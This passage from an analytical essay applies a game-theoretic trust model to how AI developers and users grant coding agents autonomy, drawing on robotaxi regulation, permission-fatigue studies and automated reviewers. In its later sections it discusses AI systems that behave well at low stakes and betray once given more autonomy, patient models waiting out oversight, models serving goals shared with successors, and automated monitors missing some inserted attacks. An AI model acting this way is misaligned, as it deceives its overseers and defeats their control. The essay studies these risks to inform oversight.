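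In each round, both players earned 1 point if they both chose Safe and 2 points if they both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player earned 0.6. These amounts were small compared with the 100-point prize for the player who was ahead at the end. If the players tied, they split the prize.

A player who chose Unsafe and then won or tied the race could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Even when the maximum was 90 per cent, choosing Unsafe once could raise a player's average earnings. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe once would win the whole prize with a 10 per cent risk of a setback. That player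 would earn about 99 points on average, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Before collecting data, they registered two main predictions. The first was that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. The second was that people's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, would predict how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held, and the difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups was close to zero.

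They added the 10 per cent group after seeing the first results. Its players behaved significantly differently from the other two groups, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. One caption says people chose Unsafe more often at the higher risks, while the regression estimates and the discussion suggest they chose it less often, as one would expect.

The paper emphasises findings from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their registered predictions had failed. The clearest finding is that, in a simple regression, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. In the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance, the estimate is smaller and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later, though this association weakens once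 the analysis accounts for the rest of the race.

The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player was more likely to switch to Unsafe the further behind they were. The effect is significant in only one of the two fullest regressions (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

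Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, because each choice depends on everything that has happened earlier in the race. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't measure how much less risk people would have taken without one. The results are at least compatible with the idea that people match a rival's haste, as firms do when they punish a rival for abandoning a slow pace by racing too. But matching can also keep a race going once someone has started it.

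### When customers punish haste

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm slows down only because of the danger of a disaster that would ruin both firms. If the danger is large enough, a firm slows down even when its rival races. If the danger is moderate, the firms slow down only if each expects the other to.

Customers who value reliability would give a firm a reason of its own to slow down. In the example with a constant hazard of 3 per cent a year above the threshold, racing is an equilibrium because a firm that slows down alone gives up half of the 6.7 per cent a year that it earns by racing, or 3.3 per cent, which is more than the hazard. If customers' distrust of rushed products cut the reward for racing by about a tenth, to just under 6 per cent, a firm that slowed down alone would give up less than 3 per cent, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

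Customers could also discourage haste by leaving a firm after a failure. This raises c in the trust game, so the principal needs a larger prize before she will abandon a slow schedule. The loss of customers falls on the firm that hurried, unlike the harm from a shared disaster, so a careful firm benefits even if its rival is careless.

For this to work, customers have to be able to tell which product is reliable, or failures have to come soon enough to matter. If serious failures are rare, the faster firm may have won the market before anyone sees the difference. The experiment also gives some reason for doubt, because its setbacks were private losses of just this kind, and people did not become noticeably more careful when the maximum risk rose from 60 to 90 per cent.

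## Ways to bind a principal to a schedule

A principal who expects to be tempted to leave the schedule can arrange in advance to lose something if she does, or she can give up the power to leave it. In the schedule that exposes every bad type in period 1, she is tempted in period 2, when continuing is worth 8.9 to her and jumping to full stakes is worth 10.5. To keep her on the schedule, a device must reduce her payoff from jumping by more than 1.6 or make the jump impossible. The agent must also know about the device from the start, because bad types betray early only if they expect no jump.

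### A reputation among many agents

A large group of agents can punish a principal for breaking her word in a way that a single agent mostly can't. Ekmekci and colleagues study a manager who employs many workers and can commit for only one period at a time. If she breaks a promise to any worker, all of them see it, and skilled workers who have not yet revealed their skill never will. So when she is tempted to break a promise, she has to weigh what she could save on some workers against what she still hopes to learn about the others.

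This works only while the manager still has something to learn about her workers. If every skilled worker revealed himself in the first month, she would have no reason to pay the promised rewards in the second. In the best arrangement, if the threat can work at all, some skilled workers reveal themselves each month and all of them do so eventually. Each then gets extra pay for unusually heavy work for a limited time, after which the manager pays him just enough to cover his effort. She pays the reward as early as she can, because she gains less by breaking her word when she owes less.

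The reward can be too expensive to be credible. In the earlier example, a unit of output requires 4 in effort from a skilled worker and 6 from an unskilled one. The manager earns 18 a month from a worker she treats as unskilled, and could earn 32 from one she knew to be skilled if she paid him nothing extra. A skilled worker who hides his skill gains 12 a month for ever, so the reward must be worth at least that much to him. If she offers 60 for 10 units, the most she can pay without attracting unskilled workers who would collect the money and then quit, a skilled worker gains 20 a month. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a month, he needs about 91 months of that gain to match what he would get by hiding.

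If one worker reveals himself each month, the manager always owes rewards to 91 others. Keeping her word for another month costs her 22 for each of them, or about 2,000. In return she learns that one more worker is skilled, which is worth 14 a month from then on, or about 1,400 in total. The workers know she would rather break her word, so nobody reveals anything. Changing the size of the job does not lower the cost of the reward enough to prevent this.

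Ekmekci and colleagues prove that when everyone is very patient, a wide enough gap in skill makes revelation possible. In the example, a unit would have to cost a skilled worker no more than about 1.2. Their theorem would then also require fewer than about three workers in ten to be skilled.

A fixed, finite group of workers causes a different problem. Once the last worker who plans to reveal himself has done so, the manager has no reason to reward him. That worker foresees this and stays hidden, which makes the worker before him the last. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier worker, so none of them reveals himself. A steady supply of new workers prevents this. A reputation therefore binds a principal only as long as she expects to need the trust of people she does not yet know.

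In the trust game, the principal's reputation can be enough to keep her from stalling. One plan that requires commitment keeps all the bad types waiting for 7.3 years and is worth 6.15 to her, compared with 4.67 for the schedule she would keep to without commitment. Just before the last step, she could gain about 0.5 by repeating the final year. But if later agents saw this and stopped believing that she would deliver full stakes on time, each of them would be worth about 1.5 less to her. Expecting just one new agent within ten years would be enough to keep her to the plan.

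A jump is harder to deter in this way, because a worker will complain to his colleagues if his manager withholds his reward, but not if she promotes him too early. Other agents learn of a jump only if the principal's decisions are public. Bad agents who learn of one then wait for a jump of their own, and the principal may not notice the loss.

### Penalties and who collects them

A penalty for skipping ahead must exceed the principal's gain from the jump, which is 1.6, or 9.3 if the schedule begins at a tenth of full stakes. If the agent receives the money, he would waive the penalty, since he wants the jump too. A third party might waive it for a small fee, because it gets nothing if the principal keeps to the schedule. The penalty therefore binds her only if nobody who could waive it would gain by doing so, as when a law imposes a fine that goes to the treasury. Even then, the agent might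 help pay the fine. A good agent also gains 1.6 from the jump in period 2, so if the two can share the penalty, it must exceed 3.2.

### When the agent can't see how firmly she is bound

In *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, Li (2026) asks what happens when only the principal knows how much she would lose by breaking a promise. In the main example, the principal is a firm that borrows from an investor. The firm offers an interest rate, r, and the investor then decides how much to invest, i. The investment brings the firm 2i and costs the investor i + i²/2. The firm owes the investor i + ri. If it defaults, a court seizes its assets and gives them to the investor, so a firm with few assets has little to lose.

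An investor who is sure that the firm will pay invests i = r, where r is the interest rate. The firm then earns r − r², which is highest when r is 50 per cent. At that rate it owes 0.75, so the investor can rely on the promise only if the firm's assets are worth at least that much. A firm with assets of 0.1 can credibly offer at most about 9.2 per cent, at which it owes 0.1.

Suppose four firms in five are strong, with assets of 1, and the rest are weak, with assets of 0.1. If the investor can't tell them apart, the two types can't each make the offer that suits them, because a weak firm would copy the strong firms' offer of 50 per cent, take the larger investment and default. The table compares the outcome when the investor knows each firm's assets with two outcomes when he doesn't.

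| Situation | Interest rate | Investment | Strong firm earns | Weak firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor knows each firm's assets | 50% strong, 9.2% weak | 0.5 strong, 0.092 weak | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| All firms offer 50%, weak ones default | 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All firms offer what a weak one can repay | 9.2% | 0.092 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The outcome in which weak firms default is an equilibrium, but Li argues that it would not last. A strong firm could offer slightly less than 20 per cent interest instead. If the investor took this as a sign of strength, he would still invest almost 0.2, and the firm would pay much less interest and earn about 0.16. A weak firm would gain nothing by making the same offer, because it never pays the interest and would receive a slightly smaller investment. The investor should therefore conclude that the offer comes from a strong firm. Economists call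 this reasoning about unexpected offers the Intuitive Criterion.

The strong firms can't settle on the lower rate either. If they all moved to it, the investor would know that any firm still offering 50 per cent was weak, so the weak firms would want to copy the lower offer. In the end, all firms offer 9.2 per cent. Everyone, including the investor, is worse off than when the weak firms defaulted, and a strong firm's extra assets earn it nothing. Under Li's assumptions, this happens however rare the weakest type is.

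For this reason, only measures that raise the worst case help. If every firm had to hold assets of at least 0.3, the weakest could credibly offer about 24 per cent, and all firms would earn about 0.18 instead of 0.083. Giving the strong firms ten times as many assets would change nothing. A certificate that a firm is strong with 99 per cent probability would not help either, because it does not rule out the weakest type. Li predicts that firms with the same credit grade all borrow on the terms that suit the weakest firm in that grade.

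Hidden penalties also undermine screening in the trust game. A one-in-four chance of an early jump in stakes was enough to keep every bad type waiting. So if one principal in four has no penalty and agents can't tell which, screening fails even for the principals who are bound. A principal whose penalty is already large enough should therefore make it visible rather than increase it.

Li's model covers a single transaction, so a firm cannot build a track record. Li notes that in papers on repeated relationships by Halac, by Li and Matouschek, and by Fahn and Klein, a principal's private information does affect the contract, unlike in Li's model. Li suggests that the difference comes either from the repetition or from the method used to choose among equilibria in those papers. The choice of equilibrium matters in the debt example, because the Intuitive Criterion rules out an outcome that everyone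 would prefer.

### An outsider who must approve each step

Requiring an outsider's approval for a jump in the stakes can stop the principal from jumping even when she wants to. But she and the agent both have a reason to persuade, replace or bypass the outsider, and the requirement binds her only if they can't.

They may not need to mislead the approver. In period 2 of the quick schedule, all the bad types have left, and full stakes would benefit everyone who remains. An approver who judged each request on its merits would agree to the jump, and bad types who foresaw this would wait for it. Kydland and Prescott's government was in the same position when it protected houses on the flood plain. The quick schedule works only if the approver has a rule that she can't waive, even when waiving it would do good.

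An approver can hold the principal to a slower pace without such a rule if she counts harm that the principal ignores. Suppose a betrayal at full stakes does 1 unit of harm to the principal and 9 to other people. With even odds that the agent is good, the principal would start at 0.47 of full stakes, but an approver who counted all the harm would start at 0.25. At every later step, she would prefer her slower schedule to a jump.

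### California's permits for driverless cars

In California, companies decide how much to entrust to their driving software, but state agencies must approve each stage on the way to commercial driverless service. There is no sign that the software is waiting for a chance to betray anyone, so the case shows how outside approval works under pressure, but not whether it exposes bad types.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) controls autonomous vehicles' access to the roads. It announced its current rules in April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A company must test its vehicles first with a safety driver and then without one before it may apply to deploy them commercially. In each testing phase, light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles and heavy ones 500,000. The company must also present a safety case,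 a structured argument that the hardware, the software and the way it runs them are safe.

A company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers. In the pilot with a safety driver, companies can't charge fares or combine passengers from different parties (CPUC 2022). The deployment programmes allow both (CPUC 2020), but companies need a DMV deployment permit before they can enter them, so they need approval from both agencies (CPUC, *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*).

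In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, the state's DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet there. In October, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month and said the company had misrepresented safety information. In August 2026, the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* still listed three Cruise permits as suspended.

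The two agencies had approved Cruise's expansion and then had to reverse it, and they relied on Cruise for much of their information. The 2026 rules give the DMV options between a request and a suspension. It can limit a company's fleet size or restrict where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive.

Waymo took years to go through the stages. According to Newsmax's *Tesla Yet to Advance California Robotaxi Permits* (2026), it logged more than 13 million test miles and obtained seven approvals between 2014 and 2023, when it gained permission to charge for driverless rides. Its latest expansion also needed approval from both agencies. The DMV approved the new areas late in 2025, according to CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego* (2026). The CPUC did not approve them until August 2026. Waymo had applied to the CPUC in January, and the agency suspended the request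 at one point, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026).

The new permit covers 18 counties and lets Waymo more than triple its service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026). Waymo said it would expand gradually, guided by its own safety framework, and launch first in San Diego while it continued testing in Sacramento. The permit only limits where Waymo may operate, so the company largely sets its own pace within those 18 counties.

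Tesla has expanded mostly outside this system. In February 2026, Newsmax reported that Tesla held only the entry-level DMV permit, had logged no autonomous test miles in California since 2019 and had not applied for further permits. Tesla had also questioned the need for minimum test mileage. It ran what it called a "robotaxi" service in the San Francisco Bay Area, with human drivers using its driver-assistance software. A CPUC official said this service ran on the kind of permit that limousine companies use, according to The News Wheel's *Tesla Is Not Running a Robotaxi Service in California, State Regulator Confirms*. Tesla therefore does not have to report the detailed trip data that Waymo does.

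Tesla also ran a small robotaxi pilot in Austin, Texas, which has far fewer regulatory barriers. By November 2026, it had deployed the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, in some American cities, according to Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026). The CPUC's list from August does not include Tesla. California's power to keep a company's driverless cars out of its taxi market doesn't let it slow the company's deployment elsewhere.

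The rules can also change. California's DMV lifted its ban on heavy driverless vehicles in April 2026, and the Teamsters union sued to have the new rules repealed. Days later, Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test driverless trucks in the state (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

### Capacity that takes time to build

A principal can't jump to full stakes if she lacks the staff, machines or vehicles for it. No judge or regulator has to enforce this limit, and the two sides can't agree to ignore it. But the limit has to be very tight to make bad types betray early.

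With short periods, an agent waits if the stakes grow faster than r − 1/x, which is always less than the discount rate r. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, limiting growth to 5 per cent a year would make agents with x above 20 betray early. If capacity could double every year and the principal used all of it, every bad type would wait. Stakes that started at a tenth of their full level would reach it in a little over three years, and the bad types would betray then, so the limit would have delayed the harm without helping the principal learn anything about the agent.

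The principal can also escape the limit by building capacity before she needs it. A robotaxi company that owns its fleet has to build every car before it can carry passengers. But Newsmax noted that Tesla's investors also expect it to sell millions of software subscriptions, and a suitable car that a customer already owns needs only the software. Where capacity is already in place, the principal could raise the stakes overnight.

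### A decision-maker who gains nothing from speed

The principal could also hand the decision to someone in her organisation who does not profit from higher stakes, much as governments leave interest rates to independent central banks. That person would have no reason to raise the stakes faster than scheduled. This works only if the agent believes the principal won't overrule or dismiss that person when the schedule becomes inconvenient.

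A delegate who is too cautious can leave the principal worse off than she would be without one. In the earlier case with even odds, c = 1 and bad types between 15 and 30, a delegate who treated betrayal as ten times as harmful would follow the 28-year schedule that suits c = 10. That schedule would be worth about 3.3 to the principal, compared with 4.7 for the one she would keep on her own. The extra caution is worthwhile only if a betrayal also harms people she doesn't take into account.

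A delegate who gains nothing from speed may also be tempted to stall. One who is blamed for betrayals but gets no credit for cooperation would put off the last step of the 7.3-year plan for as long as possible. The principal should therefore reward the delegate for following the schedule, regardless of the outcome.

### Fixed dates or evidence

The more firmly a principal binds herself to a timetable, the less she can use what she learns along the way. Suppose her agent is equally likely to be good or bad, and she can run a test that good agents always pass and bad ones pass one time in five. If the agent passes, her confidence that he is good rises from 50 to 83 per cent. If he fails, she knows he is bad and entrusts him with nothing.

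With c = 10, a principal who can use the result immediately expects about 4.2 from the relationship. If she has to ignore it and follow her usual schedule, she expects 2.5. With c = 1 the gap is much smaller, 4.9 against 4.7. Good news is worth most when betrayal would do great harm, which is also when she has the most reason to go slowly.

A step that depends on evidence avoids this drawback, but only if the agent can't fake the evidence. If bad agents recognise the test and all pass it, the principal learns nothing from the result. With c = 10, a principal who trusts it anyway sets the stakes at 0.69 when her true confidence justifies only 0.25. A record of good behaviour has the same weakness, because a bad agent can cooperate until he has met the requirement.

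California has used both waiting periods and mileage requirements. The CPUC's original driverless pilot required a company's cars to have been in permitted driverless operation for at least 30 days, according to a later CPUC proposed decision. A large company can't shorten a waiting period, but it can quickly meet a mileage requirement such as the DMV's 50,000 miles. One car that covers 100 miles a day takes 500 days to reach that total, while a hundred such cars take five. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), test vehicles in the state covered more than 9 million miles in a year, or about 50,000 every two days.

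Mileage is easy to check but is weak evidence about rare accidents. If a car drives 50,000 miles without a serious accident, we can be 95 per cent confident only that it averages fewer than one per 17,000 miles or so. The DMV's safety case can draw on much more evidence, but someone has to judge that evidence. Someone also has to judge the evidence when AI companies' safety frameworks tie precautions to measured capabilities. A principal who does this herself may be generous when she is in a hurry. With c = 1, as shown earlier, overestimating her confidence by one percentage point can be enough to make her jump.

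The principal could instead set a date for each step and let evidence delay the step but never bring it forward. She couldn't move sooner on good news, but nobody could speed up the schedule by producing flattering results. She and the agent would still have a reason to hide bad news, as the DMV accused Cruise of doing.

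## How far the model describes an AI developer

In the trust game, one principal sets the stakes, bears the loss from a betrayal and deals with the same agent throughout. An AI developer shares control of the stakes with its customers, much of the harm from a betrayal would fall on other people, and the developer replaces its models every few months.

| In the trust game | With an AI system | Fit |
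|---|---|---|
| The principal sets the stakes | The developer, the business that deploys the system and the user each set part of them | Poor |
| Gains and losses scale with the stakes | Autonomy, or how much the system may do without a person approving each step | Rough, because the harm also depends on other safeguards |
| The agent has a fixed gain from betrayal, x | Whatever would lead the system to misuse its position | Uncertain, because nobody can measure it and training may change it |
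| The principal loses c | The developer, its customers and outsiders share the loss | Poor |
| Both sides discount the future at the same rate | Rivals hurry the developer but not the AI | Poor |
| The agent stays the same | A new model takes over within months | Poor |
| The principal sees a betrayal at once, and it ends the game | A betrayal may go unnoticed, and the developer may carry on after one | Poor |

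An AI system counts as a bad type if it behaves well while little is at stake and badly once more is, even if it has no human greed. Any short trial would expose a system that misbehaved whatever the stakes, so a developer could test for that without committing to a schedule. The commitment problem concerns only systems that can tell their autonomy will grow and act accordingly. The game can't show whether any current system does this.

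### Who sets the stakes

Claude Code is a tool in which Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes and runs software. By default, it originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. But users could turn off all of these requests with a single setting, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

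Businesses can limit how much freedom their employees give a coding agent. Administrators can turn off Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar control that lets a business limit Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to reading files and changing those in its workspace.

The developer decides for users who have not expressed a preference. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, it announced that it would do the same in most Claude apps. Customers who had set a different default could keep it.

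A business that disables a mode binds its employees, but a developer that only sets a cautious default doesn't bind users who would rather turn it off. One user's caution doesn't bind other users either. The total at stake can also grow without any user changing their settings, if more people start using the system. Among active users of ChatGPT and Codex at organisations outside OpenAI, the share using Codex rose from almost nothing in August 2025 to about 17 per cent, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026).

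The trust game also assumes a single relationship, whereas the same AI model works for many people at once. Some users require their approval for every step, while others let the model act without it. A bad model that could tell them apart could behave well with careful users and betray careless ones, without waiting for anyone to raise the stakes. The careful users' good experience would then be no evidence of how the model behaves with others.

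### How approval changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from other companies' products built on Claude. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but saw only single actions in the other products. They had Claude rate almost a million of those actions for risk, autonomy and human involvement.

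People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise Claude, but by watching and interrupting it instead of approving each action. That is plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they give Claude harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users, and they may have disliked the approval prompts from the start.

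In the trust game, the principal should raise the stakes as the record of good behaviour grows, so more automatic approval can be reasonable. But it is a mistake if users approve more because they are tired of checking, and several other studies suggest that fatigue is at least part of the explanation.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4 per cent in their latest tenth. The reviewers also wrote 22 per cent fewer comments per review. Their approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so they had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they didn't measure the code's quality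 directly, so they can't rule out that it improved.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about a third said they had become less careful over time, a fifth said they approved requests by default, and fewer than half said they read requests carefully. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of the prompts.

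Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each coding session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result in support of its new default. Still, growing evidence of trustworthiness does not easily explain the fall within sessions, because a clearly dangerous command is dangerous whatever came before it.

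Users could try to bind themselves by writing rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with approval of each action and with automated review. In the experiment, 113 participants supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond what they had asked for. Salerno and colleagues report that most of the rules people wrote deferred the decision by telling the agent to ask them later, and that the rules stopped less overreach than either alternative. When the requests came, people explicitly approved most of the excessive actions.

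*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the users had let the agent act without asking for approval. The reports can't show how often automatic approval causes problems, because they leave out the sessions that went well.

### Who bears the loss

A betrayal by an AI system can harm people who had no say in its use. Under the formula for the starting stakes, a developer that bears less of the loss starts at higher stakes. Suppose the developer is 50 per cent confident in the system, the discount rate is 10 per cent a year, and a betrayal at full stakes does 40 times as much harm as a year of full cooperation brings in benefits. A developer that bore the whole loss would have c = 40 and start at 0.5⁵, or about 0.03 of full stakes. One that bore a quarter of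 it would have c = 10 and start at 0.5², or 0.25, eight times as high.

This example uses invented numbers and is not a finding of Hua and Watson. Nobody knows the values of q and c for a real AI system. The example shows only how strongly the starting point can depend on who bears the losses. With bad types between 15 and 30, as in the earlier examples, the schedule that starts at 0.25 is worth 2.5 to the developer, but outsiders lose an expected 2.5, so the net gain is zero.

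The comparison assumes that outsiders bear losses but receive no benefits. If the developer also received only a quarter of the benefits, and its customers and others got the rest, a principal who counted everyone's gains and losses would start at 0.25 too. The developer starts too high only when its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefits.

That seems most likely for very large harms, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose the developer's own loss can't exceed 10. If the total harm rises from 40 to 400, the developer still starts at 0.25, although almost any positive stakes would now be too high. Fudenberg and Koh also leave society's losses out of their model of a race between firms, and they note that a slow pace would be easier to sustain if firms counted some of those losses.

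Users seem to respond to losses they would bear themselves. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77 per cent checked requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges more carefully than other requests, and 31 per cent were more careful at work than on personal projects. About 62 per cent would never give an agent access to sensitive data. But a user who runs an agent on a company's systems may risk far more of other people's data than of their own.

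### A hurried developer and a patient AI

A developer under pressure from rivals may care much more about next year than the next decade, while an AI system might be in no hurry. Hua and Watson's proof covers only the case where both parties discount the future at the same rate. When their rates differ, we can't rely on its conclusion that a single schedule survives renegotiation, or on its formula for where that schedule starts.

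The agent's response to a given schedule depends only on his own discount rate, so the results about that response still hold. A bad type still waits if he foresees a large enough jump in the stakes, and he still betrays early only if the stakes grow more slowly than his speed limit. For short periods, that limit is r − 1/x, where r is now his own discount rate.

Patience lowers this limit. If betrayal is worth 200 years of full cooperation to an agent with a discount rate of 10 per cent, he betrays early as long as the stakes grow by less than 9.5 per cent a year. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the limit is 0.5 per cent a year, and climbing from a tenth of full stakes to the top would take about 460 years. A patient bad type may therefore pass every early round of any schedule that a company could realistically follow. Patience also helps, because an agent with a discount rate of 1 per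 cent is a good type unless betrayal is worth more than 100 years of cooperation, compared with ten years at a discount rate of 10 per cent.

The effect on the developer is less clear. A higher discount rate would probably make it start with lower stakes. But a developer in a race usually wants the prize for being first, which pushes the stakes up. People call both "impatience", though they have opposite effects, so a high discount rate is a poor stand-in for commercial pressure.

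### When a new model takes over

Anthropic's Opus models went from version 4.6 in February 2026 to version 5 by August. A good record with one model can justify high stakes for the next only if the two are alike in the relevant respect.

Suppose a developer with c = 10 is 90 per cent confident in its current model, so its stakes are 0.9², or 0.81. It thinks there is an even chance that the next model will be of the same type. Otherwise, the next model has a 50 per cent chance of being good, as the first one did. The developer's confidence in the new model is then 70 per cent, and the stakes should fall to 0.49. If training made each model's type independent of the previous one's, the stakes should fall to 0.25. A developer that leaves its customers' settings unchanged when it releases a new model is treating the new model as the same agent as the old one.

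Users seem to carry some trust over. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57 per cent were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor. Yu and colleagues found that among people who had reviewed code from more than one AI agent, approval rose by about 9 or 10 percentage points for each of three agents from different companies. It fell for a fourth, for which they had very little data. They see the increases as a sign that reviewers had changed their attitude to AI agents in general.

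Frequent replacement also changes the incentives of the AI model in use. If it can expect to last six months on average and gains nothing from what its successor does, it effectively discounts the future at 210 per cent a year instead of 10. It is then a bad type if betrayal is worth more than about half a year of cooperation, so many more models are bad types, but they also have less reason to wait. A model with x = 20 would betray early even if the stakes rose sevenfold in a year, so the developer could raise them quickly and still expose it.

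This reverses if the AI model pursues a goal that its successors share. It can then behave well for as long as it is in use so that a later model gets the higher stakes, and replacing it does not make the betrayal come sooner.

### Betrayals that nobody notices

If the principal misses some betrayals, apparent good behaviour is weaker evidence about the agent. In the first example of screening, one period of cooperation raised her confidence from 40 to 57 per cent. If she noticed only one betrayal in five, a period with no sign of betrayal would raise it to 43 per cent. An unnoticed betrayal also leaves the agent free to betray her again.

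Software practitioners are somewhat aware of this problem. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63 per cent of respondents sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. Most relied on checking the results, which works better for visible changes to code than for what an agent has read or sent elsewhere.

In the trust game, a discovered betrayal ends the relationship, but a developer with a valuable product has good reason to retrain the model and carry on. Suppose trust returned in full one year after a betrayal. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a model would then do better by betraying whenever betrayal was worth more than about one year of cooperation, instead of ten. Forgiveness would therefore turn many good types into bad ones, unless the retraining had changed the model's type.

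### Competence and trustworthiness

AI systems also get more autonomy because they have become better at their work. A manager who gives an employee harder tasks once the employee has learned the job is not necessarily cutting short a test of honesty. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If people give a system more autonomy because they have learned that it makes fewer mistakes, they have not broken a commitment to raise the stakes slowly.

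Anthropic's data on Claude Code don't cleanly separate competence from trust. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic suggests that it came not only from more capable models but also from users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product. Anthropic also thinks models can handle more autonomy than people give them, so the stakes may even be rising too slowly.

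Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code data from a software analytics company's customers and emphasises the new models instead. The longest runs lasted 70 to 100 minutes with Opus 4.6 and more than 150 minutes soon after Opus 4.7 arrived. They then settled near 90 minutes, so the new model brought little lasting change. Run length is also an imperfect measure of autonomy, because an agent may spend much of a run waiting for a test to finish.

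A more capable system can also do more harm by betraying the developer, so its competence isn't evidence of good intentions. The harm and the benefits enter the formula only as a ratio. If a better model doubles the benefits of cooperation and the harm from betrayal stays the same, a developer with c = 10 and even odds can start at 0.35 instead of 0.25. If the harm doubles too, the starting stakes don't change.

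Automated reviewers, a new safeguard, give an agent more autonomy because no person approves each step, but they may also reduce what is at stake. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. OpenAI's Auto-review also uses a separate AI agent to approve or deny actions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that it stops for human approval about 200 times less often than manual mode.

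These reviewers may well be better than tired people at catching mistakes and obvious dangers. It is less certain how well they would do against an AI system trying to get past them. The dangerous commands in the experiment were meant to be recognisable. When Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research insert artificial attacks into records of real coding work, auto mode missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after improvements.

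Researchers disagree about whether AI systems should be able to earn autonomy step by step. Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every action, and would rather ask whether people can monitor the system and intervene. Its study cites Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), who define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer. It also cites Mitchell and colleagues (2025), who argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk grows with autonomy. If they are right, no record of good behaviour could justify giving a system full autonomy.

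Shukla and colleagues have proposed Hedwig, a tool that automates part of the process by using developers' past decisions to learn when a coding agent should ask for further input. Salerno and colleagues, who describe the tool, warn designers of permission systems not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue. For the same reason, Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals. These measures could make a record of approvals more reliable, but even attentive reviewers learn only how a system behaves at the stakes at which it has already been used.

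## What AI developers promised about pace and what they did

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. In them, the companies promise to take certain precautions before they train or release more capable models. These promises are tied to capability rather than directly to the stakes in the trust game, since a company could build a more capable model without entrusting it with more. In practice, capability and stakes rise together because the companies use their strongest models for their own research, sometimes months before customers can use them.

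A company can set the timing of a step in advance, for instance by promising to wait 60 days before taking it. It can make the step depend on evidence, such as a test of its safeguards, or it can merely state what it intends to do. The value of the promise also depends on who can change it.

### A promise to pause

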